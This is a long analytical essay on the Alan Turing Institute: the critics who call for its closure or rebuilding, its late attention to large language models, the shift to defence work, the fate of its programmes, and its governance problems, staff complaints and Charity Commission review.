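Some critics doubt that a new mission can rescue the institute. In July 2025, Kyle wrote to the trustees asking them to change course. A few weeks later, the Centre for British Progress called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" and for all the trustees to be replaced. Times Higher Education's *New UK science policy thinktank aims to ‘restore joy’ to research* describes the centre as an innovation think tank formerly called UK Day One.

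### What the Centre for British Progress proposed

According to UKTN, the think tank accused the institute of falling behind the global frontier of AI research, spreading itself too thin across fields such as health, the environment and ethics, and ignoring defence and national security. Ben Johnson, a co-author of the report, said the institute had "failed to deliver" and that Britain needed a new model.

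The think tank's proposals were milder than its slogan. It wanted a completely new board, with priority for leaders from AI, defence and start-ups, and a chief executive with defence experience. The institute could make these changes while remaining the same charity, with the same staff and grant. The founding universities would have to cooperate, because each may have a trustee on the board.

The think tank was fair to say that the institute had spread itself too thin, and the institute had already accepted this. The charge about defence was wrong, at least as UKTN reported it, since defence and security work brought in more than a quarter of the institute's income by 2024-25. The think tank could fairly have complained that the institute gave defence no priority over health and the environment. The charge about the research frontier is the most serious of the three, and critics had been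 making it for two years.

### Missing large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text in enormous collections of writing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began asking why the national AI institute had been so little involved with these models.

In June 2023 the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague wrote in a joint report on AI policy, *A New National Purpose*, that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. "Demonstrably" was a strong word for the evidence they gave, which was that the latest AI strategies of the institute, Cambridge University and the government itself barely mentioned language models. The content of a strategy doesn't measure anyone's research. Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, gave a harsher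 judgement the same year, calling the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

The fullest version of the complaint is an essay from spring 2025, which Muffett (2025) republished as *How not to build an AI Institute*. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, appears to have written it, after interviewing current and former insiders, academics, research funders and civil servants. He made three specific claims:

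- The institute's output did not mention language models at all until early 2023.
- *Turing 2.0* mentioned them once in 66 pages.
- Its main conference that year had a single talk on generative AI, and the speaker was Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic.

The first claim is so broad that a single counterexample would refute it, and Chalmers did not explain how he had searched eight years of papers and reports. Anyone can check the second, but the institute published *Turing 2.0* only about four months after ChatGPT appeared and had probably drafted much of it earlier. The conference programme is better evidence of what the institute's leaders thought important, because people were widely discussing ChatGPT by then.

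The institute's senior researchers replied that language models had caught the whole world by surprise. Chalmers answered that the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, had covered them in 2019, and that British newspapers had reported on OpenAI's GPT-2 the same year. The information was public, but it is less clear that a careful scientist in 2019 should have known how much these models would matter. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who directed the institute's foundational AI research from 2022 to 2024, still described them in 2023 as "prompt completion".

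Chalmers noted that the AI Council, a group of outside experts advising the government, had also left language models out of its 2021 roadmap. But one reason to have a national institute is to notice important research before officials do. Adrian Smith, the institute's director in 2023, defended its record by listing the briefings, training and roundtables it had provided on the subject. These show that the institute helped explain the technology once it had arrived, which is useful but different from noticing it early.

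Jean Innes, who succeeded Smith as chief executive, conceded part of the point in April 2025. She argued that the institute had to modernise because its founders had set it up for data science and AI had since made huge advances, according to a Financial Times report that Slashdot reposted as *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*.

### Could it have built one?

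The institute never had the money to compete with the leading companies. Blair and Hague estimated that a training run at a company like OpenAI cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that DeepMind had spent about £1bn a year before its merger with Google's other AI team. At DeepMind's rate, the institute's £100m grant would have lasted about five weeks.

Blair and Hague anticipated this defence, saying the trouble was "not solely a question of inadequate resources" because EleutherAI, an open-source research group, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had made real progress on fairly low budgets. A small organisation can study language models, train modest ones and tell a government what is coming, even if it can't build the most powerful one. The institute is therefore open to strong criticism for its lack of foresight, but the case against it for failing to build a British rival to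 GPT-4 is weak.

Money is also a problem for the critics' alternative. Blair and Hague warned that it was better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to be "globally relevant". On the agreed schedule, £43m of the EPSRC grant will remain after March 2027 to cover two years. A successor funded with that money could do useful work in security or testing, but by Blair and Hague's rule it should not attempt frontier research.

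By 2026 a start-up, Cosine, was trying to build Britain's own frontier model. That June it announced that BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems had joined its plan to build "Lumen Sovereign" entirely on British infrastructure, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*.

### Where the money would go

Few of the institute's named critics want to close all of it. Blair and Hague wanted to wind down its AI work and have it concentrate on digital twins. The money saved would help launch Sentinel, a national laboratory for testing, understanding and controlling advanced AI. A technical expert, perhaps from a leading company, would run Sentinel, with freedom to hire quickly and pay for the necessary computing. Blair and Hague preferred a new body because they thought moving the institute to modern AI would mean replacing too many of its people.

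The government built something close to Sentinel without closing any existing body. In 2023 it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, which became the AI Security Institute (Centre for British Progress, *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*). Ministers therefore no longer need the Turing's money to fill the gap Blair and Hague identified, which weakens their argument. But the AI Security Institute also leaves the Turing with less to do in AI, which a critic could count as a reason to close it.

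Chalmers would break the institute up. He thought its defence and security programme was its one area of strength, and suggested keeping the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, the programme's policy research group, as a sister organisation to the AI Security Institute. He said AI for health belonged in universities with links to hospitals, and that many think tanks could do the ethics work. In the online magazine UnHerd (2025), he also argued for a well-funded defence technology institute that would develop drones, electronic warfare and sensors outside the Ministry of Defence, but did not say what it would cost.

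In November 2026, Times Higher Education noted that there were calls for outright closure, but these are harder to link to a detailed plan. One reader, commenting under Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* (2025), suggested considering closure because other bodies were duplicating much of the institute's public-facing work.

Official advice has stopped well short of recommending closure or a fresh start. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the entrepreneur Matt Clifford recommended that ministers consider "the full potential of the Alan Turing Institute". Chalmers took this as a polite way of saying that the institute had failed. That may be right, but the same words could support giving the institute more to do.

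### What closure would cost

The most obvious loss would be the staff. *How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025), an unsigned blog post by someone involved in the institute's finance research, argues for keeping them, saying that the institute recruited strong researchers and engineers despite competition from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others, which pay three to four times as much. If ministers broke up the teams, many of them would probably not come back for a successor.

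The same author dismissed the plan to rebuild the institute around defence as "asset stripping". The author predicted that most of the staff would not be allowed to work there, because Britain does not have enough AI experts among its own citizens. Visiting PhD students would leave, as would banks and drug companies, some of them paying about £1m a year each. Owners of sensitive data could not legally share it with researchers who were unable to explain what they would do with it.

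These drawbacks are plausible, but the post includes no figures on staff nationality, and its author had an obvious stake in the outcome. The author also assumed that a security institute would have to do all its work in secret. The Turing already runs defence research alongside open research, and a successor could do the same. The author admitted having no alternative plan.

Classified work might survive a closure better than the institute's other work. Chalmers described the defence programme as having its own team and research agenda, so the government could try to move it in one piece. Departments and agencies could agree to transfer their contracts with the institute to a new employer, but they could not force the specialists to follow. The work would also still need secure premises and continuous vetting.

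But the institute has also lost people while staying open. In May 2025 a member of the House of Lords said that three of its four science and innovation directors had resigned (Parallel Parliament), and that August Chalmers warned that the institute might lose disillusioned defence specialists. A fair assessment of closure would compare its disruption with that of reform, rather than assume that staff would otherwise stay.

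### Would a new institute be any different?

Ministers could not close the institute by themselves. Winding up the charity would normally take a vote of its Members, and any remaining assets usually have to go to similar charitable purposes. EPSRC could achieve much the same result by ending the grant. Chalmers thought this unlikely, arguing that the law stops ministers from interfering in funding decisions once they have approved UKRI's strategy, and that EPSRC's leaders were determined not to appear to give in to political pressure.

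He underestimated how much ministers could get by asking. He wrote on 14 August 2025 that the institute's leaders had told staff they had no plans to change its focus. The next day the leaders published their promise to step up defence work, and eight months later UKRI endorsed a security mission. UKRI's current strategy ends in 2027, so ministers will soon have a chance to put a replacement institute into the next strategy.

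A replacement might well inherit the old problems. Chalmers traced most of the institute's failings to EPSRC's decision to build it out of universities, whose academics kept their main jobs there and often gave the institute no more than a couple of days a week. He also said that Britain puts 80% of its non-business research money through universities, compared with 40-60% in many similar countries. If EPSRC paid for the successor and the same universities supplied its researchers, the incentives probably wouldn't change much. *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, 2025), a retrospective by a Cambridge computer scientist who was involved from the start, lists another weakness, the lack of "real long term assured funding", which a new name would not fix.

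The government could avoid the universities by employing the researchers itself, as it does at the AI Security Institute. The Centre for British Progress later proposed giving a new AI taskforce the power to direct government departments. This would suit a body that had to act quickly, but would also leave it more exposed to changes of minister. Chalmers himself counted seven different official lists of priority technologies between 2012 and 2023.

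The risk has since become clear. If Kyle had begun rebuilding the institute in July 2025, the new body would have barely started when his department closed about a year later. A former ministerial adviser took the closure as a sign that Andy Burnham's government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026).

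The institute replied to the Centre for British Progress that it was already "shaping a new phase" and would "double down" on defence. After Innes resigned, an employee who had consulted colleagues told Packer that the board and executive team also needed to be "fully refreshed". The think tank had said much the same, but the employee thought a single focus was "too narrow". By spring 2026 both the chair and the chief executive had gone, which gave the critics part of what they wanted, though the institute had not been dismantled.

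March 2029, when the grant runs out, would be a natural date for closing the institute or starting again. EPSRC could decline to renew the grant without breaking an agreement, and would have two years to relocate the defence team and any other work worth keeping.

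## The case for a broad institute independent of ministers

Other critics wanted to keep the institute but objected to how ministers were changing it. The best known is Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. In September 2025 he told Packer that some defence work would be welcome, but that making it "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute was "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was". He said the country needed a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and had wanted the institute to be that body. He also thought the government was using defence as "cover for broader institutional failure".

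The institute's history supports Clement-Jones only in part. Its charitable purpose mentions neither health nor the environment, so defence has as good a claim as they do. The security work also predates Kyle's letter. The institute's annual report for 2023-24 lists partnerships with GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the Ministry of Defence and "more recently MI5" among its achievements as an adviser to government. Clement-Jones's objection to exclusivity is stronger. Exclusivity was still a prediction when he spoke, and the programme launched six weeks later kept health and the environment, but the April 2026 panel's single mission came closer to what he feared.

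### Research that companies won't pay for

Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, found it "difficult to see" the institute making a lasting impact on the most pressing social problems if it worked mostly on defence. His comment appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO* when Jean Innes resigned. An employee similarly told Packer that the value of AI lies in its range of applications.

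The economic argument is that companies pay for research when they can charge for the result, but much useful research produces nothing they can sell. The team behind Aardvark, the Cambridge weather model, is working with meteorologists in Ghana and Senegal, because the model can run on a desktop computer in countries that can't afford a conventional forecasting service. Better forecasts there would help farmers who will never pay for a forecast. A company would also be unlikely to pay for the method that the institute's researchers developed for assessing the risks an AI system poses to human rights. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights body, adopted it in December 2024.

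Kyle would have agreed with much of this, since his own test favoured work that industry would not do. But he also asked whether an individual university could do it, and the argument is weaker on that point. It shows that somebody other than a company should pay for the research, but not that the research has to happen at the Turing.

### Advice that ministers may not want

Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, complained in his December 2025 retrospective of "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence". He wanted the institute to "speak truth to power", for example by saying that the growth of data centres in Britain is environmentally unacceptable or that autonomous weapons are unethical. A researcher paid through a Ministry of Defence contract would need courage to make the second claim in public.

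This is a plausible worry, but neither Crowcroft nor Clement-Jones gave an example of the institute softening its advice to please a security agency. Its public policy programme worked alongside the defence programme from 2018 to 2025, and advised regulators and international bodies throughout. In 2025, though, ministers wanted defence to come first. Even if the advice stayed honest, the public might reasonably trust it less, particularly on subjects where the security services have a stake, such as surveillance or facial recognition.

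An institute can be broad without being independent of ministers, though the critics also tend to treat the two as if they went together. The institute was already broad when Kyle wrote to it, and its reliance on public money still let him press it to change. If a broad institute relied on the same grant, a later minister with different priorities could press it just as easily.

In his retrospective, Crowcroft suggests a better remedy: long-term funding like that of the Max Planck institutes in Germany or INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Governments largely fund those bodies too, so he was asking for secure funding, whoever provides it. None of the institute's defenders has explained how to get a British government to agree to that after two critical reviews.

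### Secrecy and the pool of researchers

Sellahewa also warned that a narrower focus might exclude many academics, and people might then stop seeing the Turing as the national institute. In May 2025 Lord Vallance told the Lords that the institute had about 65 university partners. Vetting would probably exclude some of their researchers, and others would not want to do military work.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the results. In spring 2025 the government commissioned the institute to run a six-week project on small language models, which an organisation can run on its own computers without sending data elsewhere. The team published its full code and two technical reports, so anyone can look for mistakes or adapt the model to another task. If the work had been secret, only people with clearance could have done so.

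The loss depends on how much of the institute's work becomes secret, and the signs so far are mixed. In an October 2026 job advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, the Alan Turing Institute asks for someone to apply research in "secure, classified or otherwise sensitive environments where required" and describes contributions to open-source tools as "highly desirable". It seems to want to do both secret and open work, as it has for years. The loss would be easier to judge if the institute published the share of its projects whose results it can't release.

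### What happened to the programmes

Environmental research has fared best, perhaps because forecasting fits easily within national resilience. The October 2026 advert still includes the forecasting and sustainability missions. The institute also scheduled a public lecture for May 2026 on the environmental impact of AI, with one of its mission directors speaking, so the subject Crowcroft raised was not barred.

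Health's place at the institute is less certain. In October 2025 the institute kept its heart mission and a partnership with the drug company Roche on why patients respond differently to treatments. But the job advert lists the institute's research areas twice and omits health both times. An advert is weak evidence, and the institute's website still had a health section in 2026. Still, the institute published the advert a few weeks after its new plan was due, so the omission may be deliberate.

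The ethics and public policy work lost the most. Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, founded the public policy programme in 2018 and ran it with Cosmina Dorobantu. When the London School of Economics announced that it had hired Dorobantu, it said the programme had more than 55 full-time researchers and had worked with over 100 public bodies (LSE, 2025). The programme co-wrote guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI. Its work also informed the Online Safety Act.

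By September 2025 both directors had left, and a member of the Lords asked the government about the programme's "potential closure". Packer reported that, at a meeting after Innes resigned, managers had allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. The institute does not appear to have announced that it was closing the programme. The most recent item on its page about the programme's impact dates from February 2025.

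In its place, the 2024-25 annual report describes a "developing" digital society and policy function that would work "flexibly in response to demand". Clement-Jones wanted something quite different. An independent adviser sometimes has to raise problems that nobody in government has asked about, and a team that waits for demand will rarely do so. If the managers were right about ministers' lack of interest, there may also be little demand.

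### Where the people went

Several of the programme's senior people went to LSE. Dorobantu joined its Data Science Institute in September 2025. LSE (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had hired Florian Ostmann. He had led the Turing's work on the AI Standards Hub, a project to help people take part in setting technical standards for AI. Chris Thomas, who had assessed whether British regulators were ready for AI, came with him. Their role was to expand LSE's work on AI governance and train policymakers.

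Margetts, whose case is often the first that people cite, left the Turing in 2025, so she can't have been reacting to the April 2026 review. LSE appointed her in 2026 to set up and lead a new Global Institute for Technology and Society. She was already advising LSE by September 2025, when it announced that Dorobantu would help shape the same institute. LSE's *Professor Helen Margetts OBE FBA* gives the dates of her time at the Turing but not her reason for leaving, so it would be a guess to say that the turn to defence drove her out. The safest conclusion is that the Turing lost the founder of its policy work and that LSE is building something similar around her.

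That accounts for four of the more than 55 people in the programme. The junior researchers are much harder to trace, because they are less likely to get a press release when they move and more likely to have been on short contracts.

### Could others do the work?

The government's supporters can cite LSE as evidence that good research doesn't need the Turing. LSE (2026) reported in July that Margetts and Dorobantu had joined the science department's College of Experts, a network of independent specialists who give officials rapid advice. Officials evidently still wanted their advice, though the arrangement may not last, because the government closed the department that same month.

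This complicates the argument from independence. A university that doesn't rely on defence contracts may be a better source of dispassionate advice than a charity that gets most of its income from the state. But a university lacks the standing of a national institute. A regulator that wanted help with AI knew to go to the Turing. It may now have to choose among a dozen university centres, none of which is obliged to help.

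Health research also has other homes. UKRI's *Networks of Cardiovascular Digital Twins (CVD-Net)* names Imperial College London as the lead organisation for a large programme on digital copies of patients' hearts, in which the Turing team only takes part. If the Turing dropped its heart mission, that programme could presumably carry on. UKRI itself announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows in autumn 2026, with work ranging from personalised medicine to clean energy, so the funder has not given up on these fields. (The fellowships share a name with the institute, but the money comes from UKRI.)

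Charities and companies also pay for some of this research, on their own terms. The British Heart Foundation's *BHF calls on researchers worldwide to go above and beyond* invited bids in 2026 for a major AI scheme, but teams from any country could compete for it. GSK, a drug company, is backing an £11m centre that will build digital twins of organs, according to Health Tech World's *GSK backs £11m centre to build digital twins of organs*. Its purpose is faster drug discovery. Neither funder is likely to pay for a study of whether councils should use AI in children's social care, which was the sort of question the policy programme took on.

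### Could the institute find private money?

Innes and Gurr had told Kyle that they would continue some health and environmental work. But according to Packer, the leadership first told staff that such work might continue with money from outside government, and later that the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities.

There is no sign in the accounts that private money was about to fill the gap. The Alan Turing Institute received £9.5m from research partners of all kinds in 2024-25, down from £11.4m the year before, and only £0.2m in donations. It also expected its grant income, apart from the core grant, to fall in the short term as it wound down old projects and built up new ones. Partners such as Roche might well stay, but they would choose the research that interested them, so replacing ministers' priorities with theirs would not make the institute independent.

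An article in Lib Dem Voice proposed instead that a new organisation take on defence AI while the Turing kept its "societal mission". This would deal with the objections about secrecy and conflicts of interest, but it would also remove the institute's defence and security income. The research councils would then supply about two thirds of the remaining income, up from slightly under half. The institute would be freer of the security services but would rely more on UKRI, which asked for the security mission.

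### Was breadth the problem?

The hardest objection for defenders of a broad institute to answer is that reviewers had already tried to narrow its focus. Vallance made this point in May 2025, when Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the institute would still have a leading role in advising on AI ethics and regulation. Vallance replied that the 2023 review had found it "spread thinly across a broad area". He then listed its challenges as health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI, and did not mention ethics.

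Defenders could answer that an institute can cover several fields without running 104 projects. Five well-funded missions in five fields would be both broad and focused, and the October 2025 programme looked roughly like that. The 2023 panel's criticism doesn't rule out this approach, since that panel had welcomed a plan with three separate challenges, but the April 2026 panel's single mission leaves little or no room for it.

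The defenders have said much less about what they would cut. Crowcroft asked "Why only 4?" about the grand challenges and pointed to demand from finance and other industries. That demand may well exist, but the institute ended up with too many projects by following it. Anyone who wants the ethics programme back on a grant of about £20m a year has to say what should be cut to fund it, and so far Clement-Jones and Sellahewa have not.

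### How to tell whether the work survived

The institute could clear up a good deal by publishing a list of the 78 projects it ended, showing which it closed, which it spun out and which had finished. For the spun-out projects, it could add who now runs and funds them. Without that list, supporters can accurately cite LSE and critics the resignations, but these are selected cases.

It would also help to consider the work separately from the researchers' careers. Margetts's and Dorobantu's careers will be fine. The more useful questions are whether anyone still updates the guidance the programme wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office, whether the AI Standards Hub keeps running without Ostmann, and whether regulators can still get help when they ask for it. A survey of the 100 or so public bodies that used the programme would answer the last question fairly cheaply. For health, the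 test is whether hospitals end up using the heart models, whatever they are called and whoever funds them.

Independence is harder to check. One sign would be if the institute published a report criticising a government AI project, or a weapon the Ministry of Defence wanted to buy, and still had its grant renewed.

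## Whether structure or leadership was at fault

Almost everyone involved agrees that the institute was badly governed, but they disagree about why. The 2023 reviewers mostly blamed the way the universities and EPSRC had set it up, which made decisions slow and left much of the field unrepresented. Many staff blamed the people running it. The cause matters because a new chief executive can't fix a bad structure, and restructuring won't help much if staff no longer trust their managers.

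### The quinquennial review

The best evidence for the structural explanation is the quinquennial review, which ran from May to December 2023. No one on the review panel came from a founding university. Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired it. The other members were Julia Black of the London School of Economics, Jonathan Legh-Smith of UK Quantum, the vice-chancellor of Oxford Brookes University, the Department for Transport's chief scientific adviser, and two people from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

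Kedar Pandya of EPSRC advised the panel, and EPSRC staff acted as its secretariat. Pandya was also due to receive the panel's advice, and he wrote EPSRC's reply, which called the report "fair and impartial". This was not ideal, because the panel had to judge EPSRC's conduct as well as the institute's. But the panel criticised EPSRC several times, so Pandya's involvement does not seem to have protected EPSRC.

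The panel judged the institute on the quality of its programme, its strategy, its leadership and management, and the value it added to what others were doing. Members read the institute's documents and interviewed about 60 people, more than half of whom had a role there. The rest included industrial partners, officials, and heads of AI laboratories in Norway, Spain and the United States. Meanwhile, UKRI's auditors examined the institute's governance and use of grants. In September the panel gave its draft findings to the chief executive and the chair, then continued interviewing.

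The panel was impressed by the research. In the report EPSRC published, it praised an AI system for air traffic control, a project that brought together technologists and humanities scholars, and a laboratory set up with the Royal Statistical Society to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. It also praised the Turing Way, an online handbook on reproducible and ethical data science with more than 400 contributors, and noted IceNet, which forecasts Arctic sea ice six months ahead with about 2,000 times less computing than traditional methods.

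This praise rests on documents and interviews, and the institute chose many of the examples itself, including a list of five "Jewels in the Crown". The panel did not describe any independent scoring of the institute's papers. But the panel also said that some programmes added little to what universities were already doing, so it was not simply repeating the institute's own account.

### Why the panel blamed governance

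The panel had no agreed definition of a national institute, so it listed four criteria the Turing should meet. The institute should bring together the best people from across the country and represent Britain abroad. It should be independent, with a board on which no member has a veto. It should also have a clear role in relation to government, as an adviser or a contractor, with a register of interests.

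The institute did best at representing Britain, at least according to foreigners. Some partners called it a "one-stop shop" for reaching academics at several British universities. British interviewees were less sure that it represented them. Some saw it as a competitor for grants, and some found it hard to work out whom to approach or how to get involved.

The panel called the original governance structure a barrier to the national role. The joint venture agreement gave every trustee a veto and drew trustees into operational decisions. According to the institute's annual report for 2023-24, the board had eleven trustees until the end of August 2023. If each independently had a one in ten chance of vetoing a proposal, the board would pass fewer than a third of proposals. Real trustees rarely behave like that, and most would rather water down a plan than veto it, but watering down plans is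 also a problem for an institute that needs to close projects.

The panel did not name any decision that a veto had delayed or blocked, so it is hard to say how much damage the rule did. The auditors gave governance "moderate" assurance and said that a good system was in place, with some room for improvement. The "not fit for purpose" headline in Times Higher Education reflects the panel's view of the founders' role better than it reflects the auditors' view of the whole system.

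The auditors were harsher about grants, giving only "limited" assurance, and the panel found it difficult to work out how the institute had used its core funding. Besides the missing timesheets, the auditors' two main concerns were that the institute charged overheads at a flat rate, which it had agreed with EPSRC as a stopgap, and that it recorded core spending when cash left the bank, following earlier EPSRC guidance. EPSRC therefore contributed to two of the three problems found by the auditors of its parent body, UKRI.

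The auditors also thought EPSRC should set out more clearly what it wanted the institute to report, because the existing arrangement was causing tension. They questioned the institute's decision not to appoint an internal auditor, who would check independently that its controls worked. That decision looks worse in hindsight, because two years later whistleblowers accused the leadership of misusing public money. The 2023 audit does not support that accusation, because it found poor record-keeping rather than misuse.

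### The recommendations and the replies

The four funding conditions required the institute to clarify its strategy and produce business and financial plans by March 2024, and to change its governance by the end of that year. The business plan had to list which activities would stop. This later proved the most painful condition, because people's jobs depended on those activities.

The panel added seven recommendations. Most were for the institute, which was to plan each grand challenge, say how it would appoint the directors, work out what staff it needed, check the quality of its advice and software, and make its senior leadership more diverse. EPSRC, the science department and the institute were to define the national role together, and EPSRC was to agree when the institute could compete for UKRI grants.

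EPSRC also had to provide stable funding. In the same recommendation, the panel warned UKRI not to use the model behind the institute again, there or elsewhere, without understanding the implications. With this warning, the panel came close to saying that the founders had made a mistake.

Jean Innes, who had become chief executive in July 2023, replied for the institute. She called governance the "most crucial" condition, said the revised constitution was a major step towards acting for the whole country, and said the trustees and executives were already working on the other conditions. Pandya wrote that EPSRC had a plan of action, with some changes made and others under way, and promised a funding model in the spirit of the panel's advice. UKRI said when it announced the review's publication that it was working with the institute to carry out the recommendations.

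Neither Innes nor Pandya disputed any finding or said whether the institute had met the March deadlines, which left only general assurances about its progress.

### Owners, partners and recipients

The universities' position would have been awkward even without the veto. As Members, they are the closest thing the institute has to owners. They are also its partners, because their academics do much of its research, and they receive some of its grants. They compete with it too, since both can bid for the same public research money.

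Suppose the trustees have to choose between extending a programme led from one of the founding universities and starting one at Glasgow. The trustee nominated by that founding university has a legal duty to choose what is best for the charity. But the university gains if its programme is extended, and colleagues there may later ask the trustee how the vote went. The same problem arises if the board considers having the institute hire more of its own researchers, which could reduce the universities' grants.

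A trustee with a conflict of interest usually declares it and leaves the room, and the institute's board committees have procedures for this. These work well enough for a single grant but less well for strategy, because a decision about which fields to favour affects where all the later grants go, and the board can't send out every university nominee each time it discusses strategy.

The founders had a fair claim to power in 2015, when they put £25m into the institute. By 2023 they had stopped contributing to core costs but kept their control, which the panel found hard to justify. EPSRC's role was similarly confused. One of its officials, Neil Viner, was a trustee until August 2023, which gave the funder a veto too, on the panel's account of the rules.

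The reform of February 2024 dealt with the worst of these problems. It ended the vetoes. The founding universities can now only shortlist candidates for their seats, and the board chooses among them. The board can also remove its chair by a simple majority.

It is less clear that the trustees followed the rule that there must be at least as many independents as university nominees. At some point after November 2024, the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, the charity's entry in the public register, listed nine trustees. Either one of the five founding universities had an empty seat, or there were only four independents, one too few. Both are easy to fix, but the main purpose of the new constitution was to balance the board.

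The structural explanation is convincing for the years up to 2024. It is much less convincing as an explanation of why relations between managers and staff broke down afterwards, when no single trustee could block a decision.

### The March 2024 letter

The first public sign of trouble came in March 2024, when staff wrote to the chief operating officer Jonathan Atkins, the chief scientist Mark Girolami and Innes shortly after the institute appointed four men to lead its work on health, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research. More than 180 people signed the letter, according to Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity*.

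The letter's signatories said they did not mean to undermine the four men and looked forward to working with them. They asked how diverse the shortlists had been, what the institute did to attract applicants from under-represented groups, and whether it was listening to everyone. They counted 13 men and six women at leadership level, which meant women made up 32% of leaders but 47% of the workforce.

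If the institute had picked four people at random from its own workforce, the chance of getting four men would have been about 8%. That is low enough to justify the question but not to prove bias, particularly as senior AI researchers are mostly men. Innes replied that the institute had made its appointments "through free and fair competition and on the basis of merit", and said she welcomed discussion about what more it could do.

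The timing makes the appointments harder to defend. In its final report, completed in December 2023, the quinquennial panel asked for more diversity among programme leaders and for details of how the institute would appoint the grand challenge directors. Staff asked for much the same less than three months later, before EPSRC had published the report. The institute's leaders had already received draft feedback from the panel, so they had less excuse for being surprised.

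Three science and innovation directors had resigned by May 2025, and they appear to have held three of these four posts. Their departures suggest that the unhappiness extended to people the new leadership had itself chosen.

### Redundancies and the vote of no confidence

In October 2024, five months after EPSRC awarded the £100m grant, the institute began a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 of its 440 staff. British employers have to hold a consultation before they make 20 or more people redundant, and many of those affected usually keep their jobs. The following summer the institute told about 50 staff that they were at risk. It is not clear how many of them had also been among the 140.

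In December 2024, 93 employees, about a fifth of the workforce, wrote to the trustees to say they had no confidence in the executives and to ask the board to step in. Besides the redundancies and the gender balance, they complained about the institute's direction, poor decisions and a lack of openness, and said that staff were suffering from stress and burnout. An internal review reportedly came to similar conclusions. If so, that matters because managers can more easily dismiss a petition from people who fear for their jobs than a review they ordered themselves.

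The two letters are easy to confuse. Faragher (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations*, wrote that the 180 signatories of the March letter had no confidence in the leadership, but they had not said this. Half as many people signed the harsher letter, which may mean that fewer people were angry than it seemed, or that signing had become riskier.

In Innes's defence, she was doing what the funder had asked. The panel had told the institute to name the activities it would stop, and any chief executive who did so would have made enemies. Some of the discontent in 2024 therefore came from correcting the earlier failure to choose. If the previous leaders had been free to close a few projects each year, Innes might not have had to restructure so much of the institute at once.

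But the panel had also warned about how the change was being handled. It found that the chief executive and chair understood *Turing 2.0* well but doubted that staff had "the same clarity of focus", and it asked for a plan that would tell employees where they stood. A year later employees were still complaining about direction. In spring 2025, according to a press report summarised by Slashdot, the institute was shutting or offloading almost a quarter of its 101 projects, while Girolami said it would keep only 22 of 104. The reporter may have confused the projects being kept with those being cut, but the institute had evidently not made the plan easy to follow.

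### The whistleblowing complaints

Staff then took their concerns outside the institute. UKRI received an anonymous whistleblowing complaint and passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team. UKRI told Civil Society, a charity-sector news outlet, that it had not looked into the complaint itself because the institute is an independent legal entity (*Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute said an independent investigation had found no concerns.

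UKRI's reason for sending the complaint back to the institute is legally sound but a little weak. The institute's independence had not stopped UKRI from auditing it in 2023, and UKRI was working with ministers on its future direction. A funder also has an obvious interest in complaints about how its grant is spent. Sending the complaint to the organisation whose leaders it criticised was also unlikely to reassure whoever wrote it.

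In August 2025 a group of employees complained to the Charity Commission. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds, presiding over a "toxic internal culture" and failing to deliver the institute's mission. Faragher reported that they raised eight points, including an external threat, that the government might withdraw the £100m and cause the institute to collapse. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reported that staff linked the internal problems to the government's demand for more defence research.

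The whistleblowers are anonymous because they fear losing their jobs, and the public has not seen their evidence. The claim about public funds is especially hard to assess because it could mean anything from dishonesty to spending that the whistleblowers thought wasteful.

Innes and Gurr, the chair, assured staff that month of their commitment to "honesty, integrity and transparency". The whistleblowers called this "performative".

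Gurr gave his fullest answer in October, in the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*. He said that a third party had independently investigated every concern and had "not found any substance". He sympathised with staff over a difficult period but did not apologise, and said the institute was now "match fit". The whistleblowers, who still worked there, told the BBC that the institute's reputation was "in tatters" and that the new chapter was "the same words under a new heading".

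Gurr did not name the investigator, which makes it harder to weigh the finding that cleared the leadership on every point. That finding would be strong evidence in the leadership's favour if the investigation was independent. It would also help to know who chose the investigator and set the questions, and whether the investigator spoke to the people who had complained. It isn't clear whether this was the investigation the institute had mentioned in August, which concerned the earlier complaint to UKRI. Gurr also declared the matter settled before the Commission, as regulator, had finished its own work.

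### What the Charity Commission decided

By early September 2025 the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case. In March 2026 it closed the case, gave the trustees formal regulatory advice and guidance, and did not open a statutory inquiry. A statutory inquiry is its most serious kind of investigation and lets it use its strongest powers, such as suspending trustees or appointing a manager to run the charity.

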